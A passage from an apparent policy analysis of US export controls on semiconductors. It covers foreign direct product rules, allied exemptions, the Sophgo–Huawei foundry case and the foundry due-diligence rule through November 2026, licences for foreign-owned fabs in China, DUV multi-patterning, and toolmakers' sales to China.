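4. The scanner contains the chip and is on the equipment list, so it satisfies the product description.
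5. The scanner is going to China, so it comes under US jurisdiction.

The second step would be hard for a toolmaker to check, but BIS presumes it is met. The agency studied supply-chain data and found American tools so common in chip plants that it assumes every chip has passed through at least one. Any chip in a listed machine is therefore a red flag that the seller must resolve before shipping.

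This reasoning covers chips made abroad. If the chip comes from the United States, a matching change to the de minimis rule sets the scanner's threshold at zero. Under either rule, a €6 chip, one ten-millionth of the scanner's price, can put the whole machine under US jurisdiction. Both rules apply only because the scanner is on the list; a machine that fits none of the listed descriptions stays outside them however many chips it contains.

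### The exemption for allied countries

Even so, ASML would not need a US licence for this sale. BIS exempted 33 countries, listed in its *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. They include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. A company in an exempt country can ship equipment that falls under the new rules without a US licence, unless it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country. BIS said it exempted these countries because their governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the power to control the machines themselves. According to Timewell, shipments from Japan were still exempt from both rules in October 2026.

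The exemption does not cover every shipment or transfer a company makes. The December 2024 rule would require a US licence if ASML shipped one of its older immersion scanners to a Footnote 5 fab from Singapore instead of the Netherlands. It would also require one if ASML transferred such a scanner from one user to another inside China, although moving it from a warehouse to the fab that ordered it does not count as a transfer.

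The exemption also covers only equipment. Timewell notes that shipments from Japan are not exempt from the rules on AI chips or from the product rule that applies to Huawei. A Japanese toolmaker can therefore sell a listed machine to China with only the Japanese government's permission, while a Japanese foundry that makes a chip for Huawei may need the US government's permission.

Removing the Netherlands from the list of 33 countries would not be enough to make the scanner require a US licence. The equipment rule also excludes companies in countries with equivalent controls, and the Netherlands already controls these scanners. The Footnote 5 rule has a similar provision for allied countries outside the 33. To require a licence, BIS would also have to abolish these provisions or decide that the Dutch controls are not equivalent, perhaps by arguing that the Dutch government approves sales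 that BIS would refuse.

The table shows the result for the scanner under the exemptions as they stand, and if BIS removed them all.

| Route | With the exemptions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| De minimis rule | No US jurisdiction, because the US share is 15% | US jurisdiction if the scanner contains one listed American chip |
| Equipment rule | No US licence needed | US licence needed for any buyer in China |
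| Footnote 5 rule, for an older scanner | No US licence needed | US licence needed if the buyer is a Footnote 5 company or has an advanced logic or DRAM plant |
| US-persons rule | No licence needed for ASML's American employees | No change to this rule, but the sale itself needs a licence |
| Dutch law | Dutch licence needed | Dutch licence needed |

Without the exemptions, BIS could block the sale even if the Dutch government approved it. The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (MATCH Act), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would extend US jurisdiction in this way to suppliers in allied countries that do not adopt matching controls.

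### Objections in international law

A state may normally regulate what happens on its territory and what its own nationals do. Many governments also accept that a state has some authority over foreign conduct that threatens its security or has substantial effects inside its borders, though they disagree about how far that authority extends. The American Law Institute, a body of US judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the requirement as a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates.

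Critics see no such connection when a Dutch company sells a Dutch machine to a Chinese buyer. They argue that only people and companies have a nationality, and that using an American chip or etching machine to make a product does not put that product under American law. The US government responds mainly on security grounds. BIS argues that advanced chips contribute to Chinese weapons and surveillance, and that a foreign machine that could not exist without American technology should face the same restrictions as an American one. This explains why the United States cares about the sale, but it does not settle whether the United States or the Netherlands has the right to decide if the sale can go ahead.

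The two sides had much the same argument in 1982. That June, President Reagan extended US sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made equipment under American licences. The European Community protested that this violated international law and that goods and technology have no nationality. In September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver seismic equipment for the Soviet Union despite the American ban. Britain and France also told companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. The sanctions failed because several allied governments resisted together. They have not done so over chip equipment, where the exemption has given them less reason to resist.

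The Dutch objection has hardly changed since then. The Dutch government rejects the MATCH Act's reach abroad and says each country should make its own decisions about exports, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026).

A government that objects to foreign rules can pass a blocking statute, which forbids companies to comply with particular ones. The European Union's statute, in place since 1996, covers specific US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. It would apply to chip equipment only if the EU added the US export regulations to its list. The statute has not worked well. The EU added more Iran sanctions to the list in August 2018, but the French energy company Total gave up its Iranian gas project that same month because losing access to American finance would have cost it more than disobeying the EU.

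China has rules against foreign laws that interfere with its trade, and it can enforce them against companies with customers and staff in the country. In April 2026 it combined several of these powers in regulations on supply-chain security, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A toolmaker could therefore be punished in China for obeying US law and in the United States for breaking it. The US regulations do not relieve a company of its obligations under foreign law, nor do they accept those obligations as an excuse for violating US rules.

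### Can toolmakers do without American technology?

Foreign companies can also respond by using less American technology. Under the ordinary de minimis rule, replacing a few parts can be enough. If controlled American parts make up 27% of a machine's value, replacing an eighth of them brings the share below 25% and takes the machine outside the rule. Under the chip presumption, a toolmaker could replace every American part except one chip and still be under US jurisdiction. Toolmakers therefore have less reason to replace a few parts, but would gain much more if they managed to remove American technology completely. CSIS warns that blunt controls accelerate China's efforts to build its own equipment and shorten the period in which Western machines remain indispensable.

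Defenders of the rules reply that nobody can remove American technology completely any time soon. To do so, ASML would need chips from plants with no American equipment in fabrication, packaging or testing, and BIS found such equipment almost everywhere. ASML would also have to replace the American parts and technology in the scanner. In 2020, TSMC's C.C. Wei dismissed the idea of an advanced production line without American content.

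Wei's view is good evidence for advanced chips, but most of the chips that control a scanner are older types. A fab might be able to make those with Japanese and European equipment, so avoiding American tools would be easier for ASML's suppliers than for TSMC. It would still be slow and expensive, because someone would have to equip a plant for a small market, and ASML would have to redesign and retest machines that its customers expect to run almost without interruption. The argument that toolmakers cannot escape US controls is convincing for the next few years but weaker over a decade, particularly if Washington removes the exemption, because allied companies would then have the same reason as Chinese companies to avoid American technology.

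### Why foreign companies comply

BIS has little direct power in other countries. Its officials can investigate and inspect abroad, but the regulations direct them to respect the host country's laws as far as possible. BIS therefore depends on companies to classify their own machines, investigate red flags and report honestly. Suppliers can give customers a standard certificate stating that an item would come under the foreign direct product rule, but the certificate is voluntary and does not replace the customer's own checks.

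The need for American parts and technology is a better explanation for why companies such as ASML comply than fear of losing American customers. ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025 and about 16% in the United States, according to CSIS. The US government can threaten to cut off ASML's American parts and technology without going through a Dutch court, but the threat works only as long as ASML needs them.

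US jurisdiction over foreign machines is most effective against companies in allied countries, whose governments already have export controls of their own, and least effective against the Chinese toolmakers trying to replace those companies. As written, the Footnote 5 rule can require a US licence when a company in Shanghai sells an etching machine to a listed fab across town, because the machine contains chips. But BIS has almost no way to learn of such a sale, and a company already on the Entity List has less to lose by making it.

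## Controls on what foundries may make and for whom

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020 but kept making chips for other Chinese companies. It relied heavily on those customers to tell it what their chips could do and who would use them. Huawei got TSMC to make its chips again by having another company place the orders.

### How Huawei ordered through Sophgo

That company was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes Bitcoin-mining machines. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the US and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, the chips TSMC made for Sophgo were Ascend 910Bs.

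In November 2024 BIS told TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm or below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and other companies, most of them in China, to the Entity List. That month it also issued the foundry due diligence rule, which Alper described in August 2026 as a response to the Sophgo case.

The best-known estimate of the number of dies, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is more than 2.9 million (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). CSIS, citing government officials, had earlier put the number at more than 2 million. At two dies per chip, 2.9 million would be enough for at most 1.45 million Ascend 910Cs. Huawei stockpiled the dies and drew on them through 2024 and 2025.

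A wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so TSMC would have needed at least 36,000 wafers, and more to make up for defective dies. That is about 0.3% of what TSMC could produce in a year even in 2020, although it would have been a larger share of its 7 nm production. Huawei could therefore obtain a two-year supply without becoming one of TSMC's biggest customers.

Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply orders worth at least $500 million, or about $170 per die. BIS does not appear to have announced a penalty or a settlement since then. The product rule for Huawei applies only if the foundry knows, or has reason to know, that Huawei is involved, so a case against TSMC would probably depend on which warning signs it missed.

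### Why BIS replaced a warning sign with a presumption

In October 2023 BIS had given foundries a red flag to look for: a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why this was inadequate. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors are powerful enough to need a licence, and foundries had no guidance on those. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Some contracts prevented foundries from examining the customer's design file, and even with the file, a foundry could struggle to work out the chip's performance.

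BIS therefore based the new rule on facts that manufacturers can check themselves. A foundry always knows which process node it is using. It can also estimate the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process, if it or the packaging company knows which dies will go into the finished chip.

The rule starts from the presumption that an advanced logic die is a restricted AI chip. Foundries and packaging companies had to follow it from 31 January 2025. For each order, the procedure was as follows:

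1. **Check the process.** The presumption applies to logic dies made at 16/14 nm or below, and to any logic die with a non-planar transistor design, meaning one with a three-dimensional structure. It does not apply to older kinds of logic chip.
2. **Check the designer.** If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the foundry can rely on a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits for restricted AI chips.
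3. **Check the package.** If the designer has neither status, the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed countries, and attest that the transistor count is below the limit. A packaging company approved by BIS can make the same statement for chips that it packages.
4. **Otherwise, treat the die as a restricted AI chip.** The foundry then needs a licence wherever such a chip would need one.

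In the second step, a chip is restricted if it has a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre.

The transistor limit in the third step is 30 billion, with or without high-bandwidth memory. For chips without this memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no figure for 2028. Leading AI chips usually have high-bandwidth memory, so a higher limit for chips without it carries less risk.

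### Approved and authorised designers

BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Taiwan's MediaTek, Boeing and Tesla. A committee of US agencies reviews applications from other designers. Applicants must describe their ownership and any links to governments or armed forces, and agree to let US officials inspect their sites. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China are not eligible.

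Authorised status was a temporary arrangement for designers that were not on the list. Until 13 April 2026, it was open to any designer headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two groups of US partners, unless the designer was located in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The designer had to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry reported to BIS every quarter along with the products and quantities it had sold. The foundry also had to complete a questionnaire about the customer, with questions such as whether any party seemed to be overpaying or had named a freight forwarder as the final destination.

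After that date, a designer had to apply for approval to become authorised, and the status lapsed 180 days after the application unless BIS had approved it. A company that applied on 13 April would have lost the status on 10 October without that approval.

BIS also named 24 approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. A foundry that packages a chip must do so outside China, but the rule sets no such condition for approved packaging companies such as Amkor, which has a plant in Shanghai.

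### A phone chip and a disguised AI chip

Suppose a Chinese company orders a 110 mm² phone processor from TSMC. Patel and colleagues report that Xiaomi and Oppo both had phone processors made there. On TSMC's N3P process, at 224 million transistors per square millimetre, the chip would have an estimated 25 billion transistors. This method usually overestimates the count, since few designs use the full density, but the estimate is already below the limit of 30 billion. TSMC could package the chip in Taiwan, sign the statement and deliver it without a licence under the January 2025 rule. If the estimate had been just above 30 billion, TSMC could have made a more exact count from the design file.

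Suppose a second Chinese company orders a 665 mm² die on TSMC's 7 nm process and describes it as a video processor. At about 90 million transistors per square millimetre, the die would have an estimated 60 billion transistors. The customer can't become an approved or authorised designer because it is Chinese, so its own description of the chip does not count. The die is also too large for a transistor statement, so the presumption stands. TSMC therefore needs a licence to deliver the chip, even if it has no proof that the chip is for AI and does not know that Huawei is behind the order.

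The customer might respond by ordering a 300 mm² die with about 27 billion transistors and planning to put two in each package. But the BIS limit applies to the total for all the advanced logic dies in the finished package, which would be about 54 billion. If TSMC packages the chip, it will see both dies. If the customer wants to take unpackaged dies to a company that BIS has not approved, nobody can give a valid statement about the total, and the presumption again stands.

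A package with only one of these dies would still pass, even with high-bandwidth memory attached. BIS considers it very unlikely that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. A buyer could connect many small chips, but would need more packages and networking equipment to get the same computing power. The rule makes small, inefficient AI chips harder to detect than large ones. That weakness is probably acceptable if the aim is to keep Huawei from obtaining leading designs.

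### A gap opened in May 2025

A die that fails all these checks needs a licence only if restricted AI chips need one for that destination and buyer. In January 2025, just before the foundry rule, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for leading AI chips almost everywhere. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

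The announcement removed the licence requirement that the foundry rule depended on for many countries. It did not mention repealing the foundry rule itself, though some later coverage, including the article in Tom's Hardware, confused the two. In a July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule works only if the government enforces the underlying licence requirements. She cited a June 2026 Politico report that the Commerce Department had dropped tighter guidance for chipmakers.

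The concern was that TSMC could send unpackaged dies to an unapproved designer in Singapore, for example, without going through the rule's checks. Shipments to companies with Chinese parents still needed licences, wherever those companies were, so TSMC would have had to stop shipping if it discovered such a parent. But front companies are set up to hide their parents, and without the presumption TSMC would again have to rely on what the customer told it.

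Members of Congress from both parties asked BIS to act. In June 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, wrote to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler about Chinese companies' subsidiaries ordering custom chips from foundries. They warned that this gap could "substantially undermine every other restriction" on China's access to advanced computing, according to the Taipei Times. In August, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule remained in effect. Moolenaar supported dropping the Diffusion Rule, so the dispute was about more than whether to keep the previous administration's policies.

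Some evidence suggests that front companies were still using TSMC after the Sophgo case. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed Huawei was getting network switch chips made there through shell companies, and that it had also managed to have a server processor made on TSMC's 5 nm process. They did not say when TSMC made these chips, and Huawei may have stockpiled some before the rule took effect. Supplying such chips to Huawei would be illegal, but they would not necessarily exceed the transistor limit, so the rule's technical checks might not reveal Huawei's involvement.

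### What changed in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly closed the gap. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about Chinese companies renting computing power abroad, but it also changes the foundry rule. BIS formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement, restored the earlier requirements for China and other countries that it regards as security or weapons-proliferation risks, and extended them to five more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia.

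BIS also reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in any of these countries, or with an ultimate parent there. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean trade newspaper, 이 (2026) reports that these designers can no longer rely on a transistor statement from a foundry or approved packaging company, and that only the route for approved and authorised designers remains. 이 says the change targets Chinese-funded companies in Southeast Asia that split a design to keep its transistor count below the limit, then have AI chips made in South Korea or Taiwan.

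An independent designer in Singapore therefore has to apply for approval. It cannot become authorised in the meantime, because Singapore is not in the groups of partner countries that qualify. A designer headquartered in China has no route left, because BIS does not accept Chinese companies as approved or authorised designers. If the rules are applied as written, the Chinese phone processor in the earlier example now needs a licence, even though it has only 25 billion transistors and nobody suspects it of being an AI chip.

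The table shows when TSMC would need a licence to deliver several kinds of chip from Taiwan.

| Order | January 2025 rule as written | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip designed by MediaTek, an approved designer | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Phone chip below 30 billion transistors, from a Chinese designer | No licence if TSMC or an approved packaging company attests to the count | Same | Licence |
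| Large AI chip from a Chinese designer | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Large AI chip for a front company in Singapore | Licence | Licence if TSMC discovers the Chinese parent | Licence |

The last row shows the main improvement, which is that a licence is now required even if TSMC hasn't uncovered the front company's owner. However, if the front company were in a country outside the listed groups, its large die would be presumed to be a restricted AI chip, but there is no longer a worldwide licence requirement for delivering one. Whether a licence was required would again depend on whether the foundry found the Chinese parent. BIS says foundries must look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership and control, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or stricter export rules.

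Most established designers should notice little change. BIS kept an exception that lets companies send restricted chips for production to private manufacturers outside China and other embargoed countries, if an approved or authorised company designed the chips. The exception matters because many packaging plants are in Malaysia and Singapore, which now have licence requirements of their own. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS will accept comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may still change.

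### Objections from chip companies

The foundry rule applies to far more than AI chips. Every phone, car and network processor made at 16/14 nm or below is presumed restricted until documents show otherwise. Large designers can clear their chips with a datasheet because they are on the approved list. According to 이, mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status used the transistor statements. The November changes therefore fall hardest on small companies in the affected countries, including those with no Chinese connection.

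South Korean manufacturers also fear losing business. Samsung's foundry needs new customers more than TSMC does. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, and their approval is less useful now that they cannot use it to clear chips from Chinese and Southeast Asian designers.

Rising transistor density will also make the transistor limit stricter in practice. A die can cover about 330 mm² before it reaches 30 billion transistors at the density of TSMC's 7 nm process, but only 134 mm² at N3P's density. BIS will have raised the limit by a third by 2029, but density rose about two and a half times between those two processes. More ordinary processors will exceed the limit as their designers move to newer nodes, unless BIS raises it faster or approves more companies.

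BIS answers that companies had asked for clearer instructions after the 2022 controls, and that a fixed transistor limit is easier to follow than a duty to spot suspicious customers. It also argues that reporting through foundries keeps the burden small because few companies can make advanced chips. This is a fair defence of the original rule, which left a simple way to clear small chips, whoever designed them. It is less convincing for the November version, which removes that option for a Chinese phone-chip designer without any new evidence that chips of that size are going into AI systems.

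Restricting Chinese phone chips might also be justified as a way to limit SMIC's output of AI chips. Patel and colleagues point out that when Xiaomi and Oppo use TSMC, SMIC has less need to make phone processors and can devote more of its advanced production to AI chips. If those phone orders went to SMIC, they would compete with Huawei's AI chips for the same wafers, but they would also give SMIC more revenue and experience, which would help it expand. BIS can decide which effect it prefers when it rules on licence applications, and its rulings on phone chips will matter more to Chinese designers than the wording of the presumption.

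### Foreign-owned fabs in China

Foreign companies also make chips inside China. Samsung produces NAND flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and owns a NAND plant in Dalian that it bought from Intel. TSMC has a fab in Nanjing that makes 28 nm and 16 nm logic chips. The Korean-owned plants are important to world supply. By industry estimates, Xi'an makes roughly a third of Samsung's NAND, and Wuxi makes a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM.

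Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC run fabs in China that use American equipment, and much of what those fabs make counts as advanced under US rules. When BIS restricted equipment for advanced-node fabs in China in October 2022, it promised case-by-case review for foreign-owned fabs, while Chinese-owned ones, such as SMIC's, faced a presumption of denial. It also gave the three companies temporary authorisations to keep bringing in equipment.

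In October 2023 BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix "validated end-user" status, which has no expiry date. It lets a company receive listed goods at a particular site without a separate licence for each shipment. TSMC's Nanjing fab obtained the same status in 2024.

The case for these authorisations was that the fabs belonged to companies from friendly countries, which had their own reasons to keep their technology from Chinese competitors. Cutting off the fabs would also have hurt customers around the world. The case against was that the machines were still in China, where local engineers could learn to run them and the government could put pressure on the owners. American companies also complained of unequal treatment, since a US chipmaker with a fab in China could not count on the same authorisation.

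On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the authorisations for Samsung, SK Hynix and the Dalian plant, and TSMC soon learned that its Nanjing plant would lose its authorisation too. The change took effect on 31 December. BIS said it intended to grant licences for running the companies' existing fabs, but not for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. It expected about 1,000 additional licence applications a year.

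The US government settled on annual licences rather than separate applications for every delivery, which would have been a serious problem for fabs that constantly consume spare parts and chemicals. At the end of December 2025 it approved shipments to the Samsung and SK Hynix plants, and TSMC announced on 1 January 2026 that its Nanjing plant had also received an annual licence. These first licences expire at the end of December 2026. The companies can keep operating, but they have to plan their purchases in advance and reapply each year.

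For memory fabs, a ban on upgrades could eventually matter as much as a ban on equipment. Manufacturers reduce their costs by moving to denser DRAM and adding layers to NAND, so a plant that cannot upgrade gradually becomes less competitive. A ban on upgrades therefore lets Washington reduce China's role in Korean memory production without an abrupt loss of supply. The drawbacks are greater when memory is scarce, as it was in 2026, and some of the lost business could go to Chinese memory makers.

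The foundry rule also applies to TSMC's Nanjing fab, because the presumption covers deliveries inside China and begins at 16 nm. The fab's annual licence allows it to receive equipment, but does not determine which customers may receive its chips. Since November, a 16 nm chip that the fab makes for a Chinese designer appears to need a separate licence.

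## Controls on chipmaking machines

BIS tries to limit the output of SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers by restricting the machines they can buy. A sale can need a licence because of the machine, the fab or the buyer, but each test has a weakness. The countrywide list covers only machines that officials have described, the fab test depends on what a seller knows about a distant factory, and a buyer can get around the Entity List by setting up a new company. These weaknesses matter more because chipmakers can make AI chips without EUV machines, which ASML has never shipped to China. Immersion machines can also print 7 nm chips, and Chinese fabs have bought them in large numbers.

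### How a fab prints 7 nm chips without EUV

Engineers describe fine patterns by their pitch, the distance from one line to the next. When lines and gaps are equally wide, the pitch is twice the smallest feature size, which is given by the formula CD = k₁ × λ / NA. For a regular pattern printed in one exposure, the physical lower limit of k₁ is 0.25.

| | DUV immersion | Standard EUV |
|---|---|---|
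| λ / NA | 193 nm / 1.35 = 143 nm | 13.5 nm / 0.33 = 41 nm |
| k₁ in practice | about 0.27 | about 0.32 |
| Smallest feature | 38 nm | 13 nm |
| Smallest pitch in one exposure | 76 nm | 26 nm |

Immersion machines are already so close to the limit for k₁ that better optics or masks can make almost no improvement to their resolution. The finest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a pitch of just under 40 nm. An EUV machine can print that in one exposure, while an immersion machine has to print a coarser pattern whose pitch is then halved.

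The most direct method is to print the pattern in two parts:

1. The fab prints every second line, at a pitch of 76 nm, and etches these lines into a hard film on the wafer, narrowing them to 19 nm.
2. It coats the wafer with fresh photoresist.
3. With a second mask, it prints the remaining lines in the gaps between the first ones.
4. It etches these into the same film, which now holds the whole pattern at a pitch of 38 nm, and transfers the pattern to the layer underneath.

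The third step must be very accurate, because each gap in the finished pattern should be 19 nm wide. If the second exposure lands 2.4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16.6 and 21.4 nm, and some neighbouring wires may touch. Engineers call this alignment error "overlay", and BIS uses it to separate better immersion machines from worse ones.

Another method, self-aligned patterning, avoids the second alignment. The fab prints temporary lines and coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines. Removing the lines leaves two thin walls for each one, at half the original pitch. The fab can then repeat the process, using these walls as the temporary lines. Applied Materials' *Advanced Patterning* describes this quadruple version as one lithography step and two depositions. It reduces a 76 nm pitch to 19 nm. *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing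 with SAQP-Class Patterning*, by chentfred, gives 19 nm as the limit for immersion.

Self-aligned patterning makes long parallel lines, which the fab still has to cut into separate wires. For the finest wiring of 5 nm-class chips, a fab with only immersion machines would need quadruple patterning for the lines and three more rounds of printing and etching for the cuts, according to *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, a paper from the Belgian research institute imec. That makes four exposures where a fab with EUV might need one.

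Using several immersion exposures in place of one EUV exposure reduces both the number of wafers each scanner can finish and the share of chips that work. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chip has ten layers that each need either one EUV exposure or three immersion exposures. The immersion fab needs 30 exposures per wafer instead of ten, so a scanner that makes 240 wafer exposures an hour can complete all ten layers on only eight wafers an hour. If each exposure and the etching that follows it spoil 1% of the dies, 74% survive the 30 passes, compared with 90% for ten.

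At 7 nm, the extra immersion passes needed without EUV are tolerable. TSMC's first 7 nm process, which went into volume production in 2018, used no EUV. According to an article on the industry site SemiWiki, printing a layer twice with immersion is also much cheaper than one EUV exposure and takes half the energy.

The disadvantages grow at finer pitches. Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Patterning Problems Grow*, a trade publication article, warned that splitting wires over several masks can reduce a chip's performance as well as its yield. SMIC is still pursuing finer pitches, and its patent applications describe a 24 nm pitch, with quadruple patterning in the densest zones of the chip and double patterning elsewhere, according to chentfred's *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*. That pitch would be fine enough for wiring beyond the 5 nm class, although a patent application is not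 evidence of good yields.

A fab that uses multi-patterning instead of EUV needs more deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection for each extra pass. It therefore depends more on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron, and controls on those machines can limit how many 7 nm chips it makes.

### Three rounds of US rules

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out which logic, DRAM and NAND chips make a fab advanced. The table below gives the thresholds from its *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), along with later changes. Sellers needed a licence for any goods under US jurisdiction that they knew a Chinese fab making such chips would use in production. As JD Supra explains, this included ordinary goods on no control list, and it applied to everything made at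 that fab, including older chips.

A company needs a licence to ship chipmaking equipment or materials to China for chip production if it does not know whether the fab makes advanced chips. BIS later confirmed that a distributor who cannot tell which goods will go to which kind of fab needs a licence for the whole shipment, except for any goods it can show are not for chip production. Several companies asked BIS to publish a list of advanced fabs instead, because two exporters could investigate the same customer and reach different conclusions. BIS said that it preferred to name companies where possible but that no list would be complete.

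The first countrywide list, also from October 2022, consisted of deposition machines, and parts of it were badly drafted. Commenters pointed out that one entry included a type of tungsten deposition machine that fabs had used for 90 nm chips for more than twenty years. Another covered machines for thin cobalt layers that were common at 65 nm. In October 2023 BIS dropped the cobalt entry and narrowed the tungsten one. In many entries it also replaced "capable of" with "designed for" or similar words, since an old machine may be capable of a process it was not bought for.

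The same revision made the list much longer. BIS added etching machines that remove silicon-germanium far faster than silicon. Fabs need these for the newest transistors, which they make by removing silicon-germanium from between layers of silicon. It also added many more deposition machines and, for the first time, immersion scanners with an overlay of 2.4 nm or less. Besides China, the licence requirement now applied to Macau and all countries under a US arms embargo.

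BIS divided the scanners into two groups by overlay accuracy, with the line at 1.50 nm. ASML's NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i are in the more accurate group, and the Dutch government restricted their export to China in late 2023. The NXT:1980i and the older 1970i are in the less accurate group. The United States claimed authority over Dutch-made machines in that group only if they were going to fabs that make advanced logic chips.

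Machines on both sides of the 1.50 nm line can print 7 nm chips, though the more accurate ones do it better. The House Select Committee on the CCP reports that the 1980i can reach 7 nm and that the more accurate machines can reach 5 nm and in some cases 3 nm, probably at reduced yields. A Chinese fab can make up some of the difference by buying a larger number of less accurate machines. Chinese companies nearly tripled their orders for the 1980i between 2023 and 2024, while their orders for the 2050i and 2100i fell to zero.

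In December 2024 BIS moved the less accurate scanners to a new list, along with etching, deposition, cleaning and other machines that are useful for both old and new chips. Exporters need a licence to send machines on this list to particular fabs, but not to China as a whole. BIS added the Footnote 5 rule to cover foreign-made machines going to those fabs. On the same day it added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

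BIS also replaced the DRAM threshold, because memory makers could increase density without reducing the half-pitch. DRAM now counts as advanced if each memory cell covers less than 0.0019 square micrometres (1,900 square nanometres), or if the chip holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. In the usual layout, a cell covers six times the square of the half-pitch, so the old limit of 18 nm corresponds to 1,944 square nanometres, close to the new threshold. A more compact layout needs only four times the square, so a 20 nm process would have cells of 1,600 square nanometres and count as advanced, which it would not have done under the old limit. The density limit also extends the definition to high-bandwidth memory.

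| | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countrywide list | Deposition machines | More deposition machines, etching machines, immersion scanners | Less accurate scanners moved to a list for particular fabs |
| Advanced logic | 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Advanced DRAM | Half-pitch of 18 nm or less | Unchanged | Cell below 0.0019 µm², or more than 0.288 Gb/mm² |
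| Advanced NAND | 128 layers or more | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### What the toolmakers sold to China

*Selling the Forges of the Future*, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP on 7 October 2025, provides the best evidence on how these rules affected sales. Over 11 months, the committee collected sales data from all five toolmakers for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It let each company comment on the findings about itself, but otherwise assumed that the companies' figures were accurate. The investigation did not look for illegal conduct, and the committee does not allege that any toolmaker broke US, Dutch or Japanese law.

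Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five companies' machines and services in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of the toolmakers' worldwide revenue rose from about 25% to 39%. State-owned companies accounted for 69% of the Chinese total.

China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. China accounted for only 36% of ASML's revenue in 2024, because the EUV machines that ASML sells elsewhere are far more expensive.

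These purchases include machines for every kind of chip, so they are a poor measure of China's capacity to make advanced chips. Buyers who expect stricter controls also have a reason to order early. Still, total sales grew by two-thirds while the United States was introducing its toughest equipment controls yet on China, so it is hard to argue that the controls cut Chinese chipmakers off from foreign equipment in general.

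The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List or either of two US lists of military-linked companies, and their known affiliates. Of these lists, only the Entity List brings a licence requirement for equipment. In 2024 the three American toolmakers together sold $786 million of equipment to companies that were restricted at the time, 56% less than in 2022. Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion, and the two companies' combined sales to restricted buyers had more than tripled since 2022.

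Part of that increase may have come from the United States adding existing customers to the list of restricted buyers, since everything they went on buying then counted toward the total. ASML's sales are also weak evidence that American companies lost business, because none of them makes lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence, because it competes directly with Lam and Applied Materials. Figures from the first months of 2025 suggested that sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted buyers had fallen, though they were still above their 2022 level.

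### Substitute companies and neighbouring fabs

Lam's sales show how a company list can lose its effect. The share of Lam's Chinese revenue from customers that were already restricted fell from 29% in 2023 to 7% in 2024. The share from all customers restricted by February 2025 rose from 39% to 59% over the same period. The difference between these shares is the revenue from customers that the United States restricted only later, which rose from about 10% to 52%.

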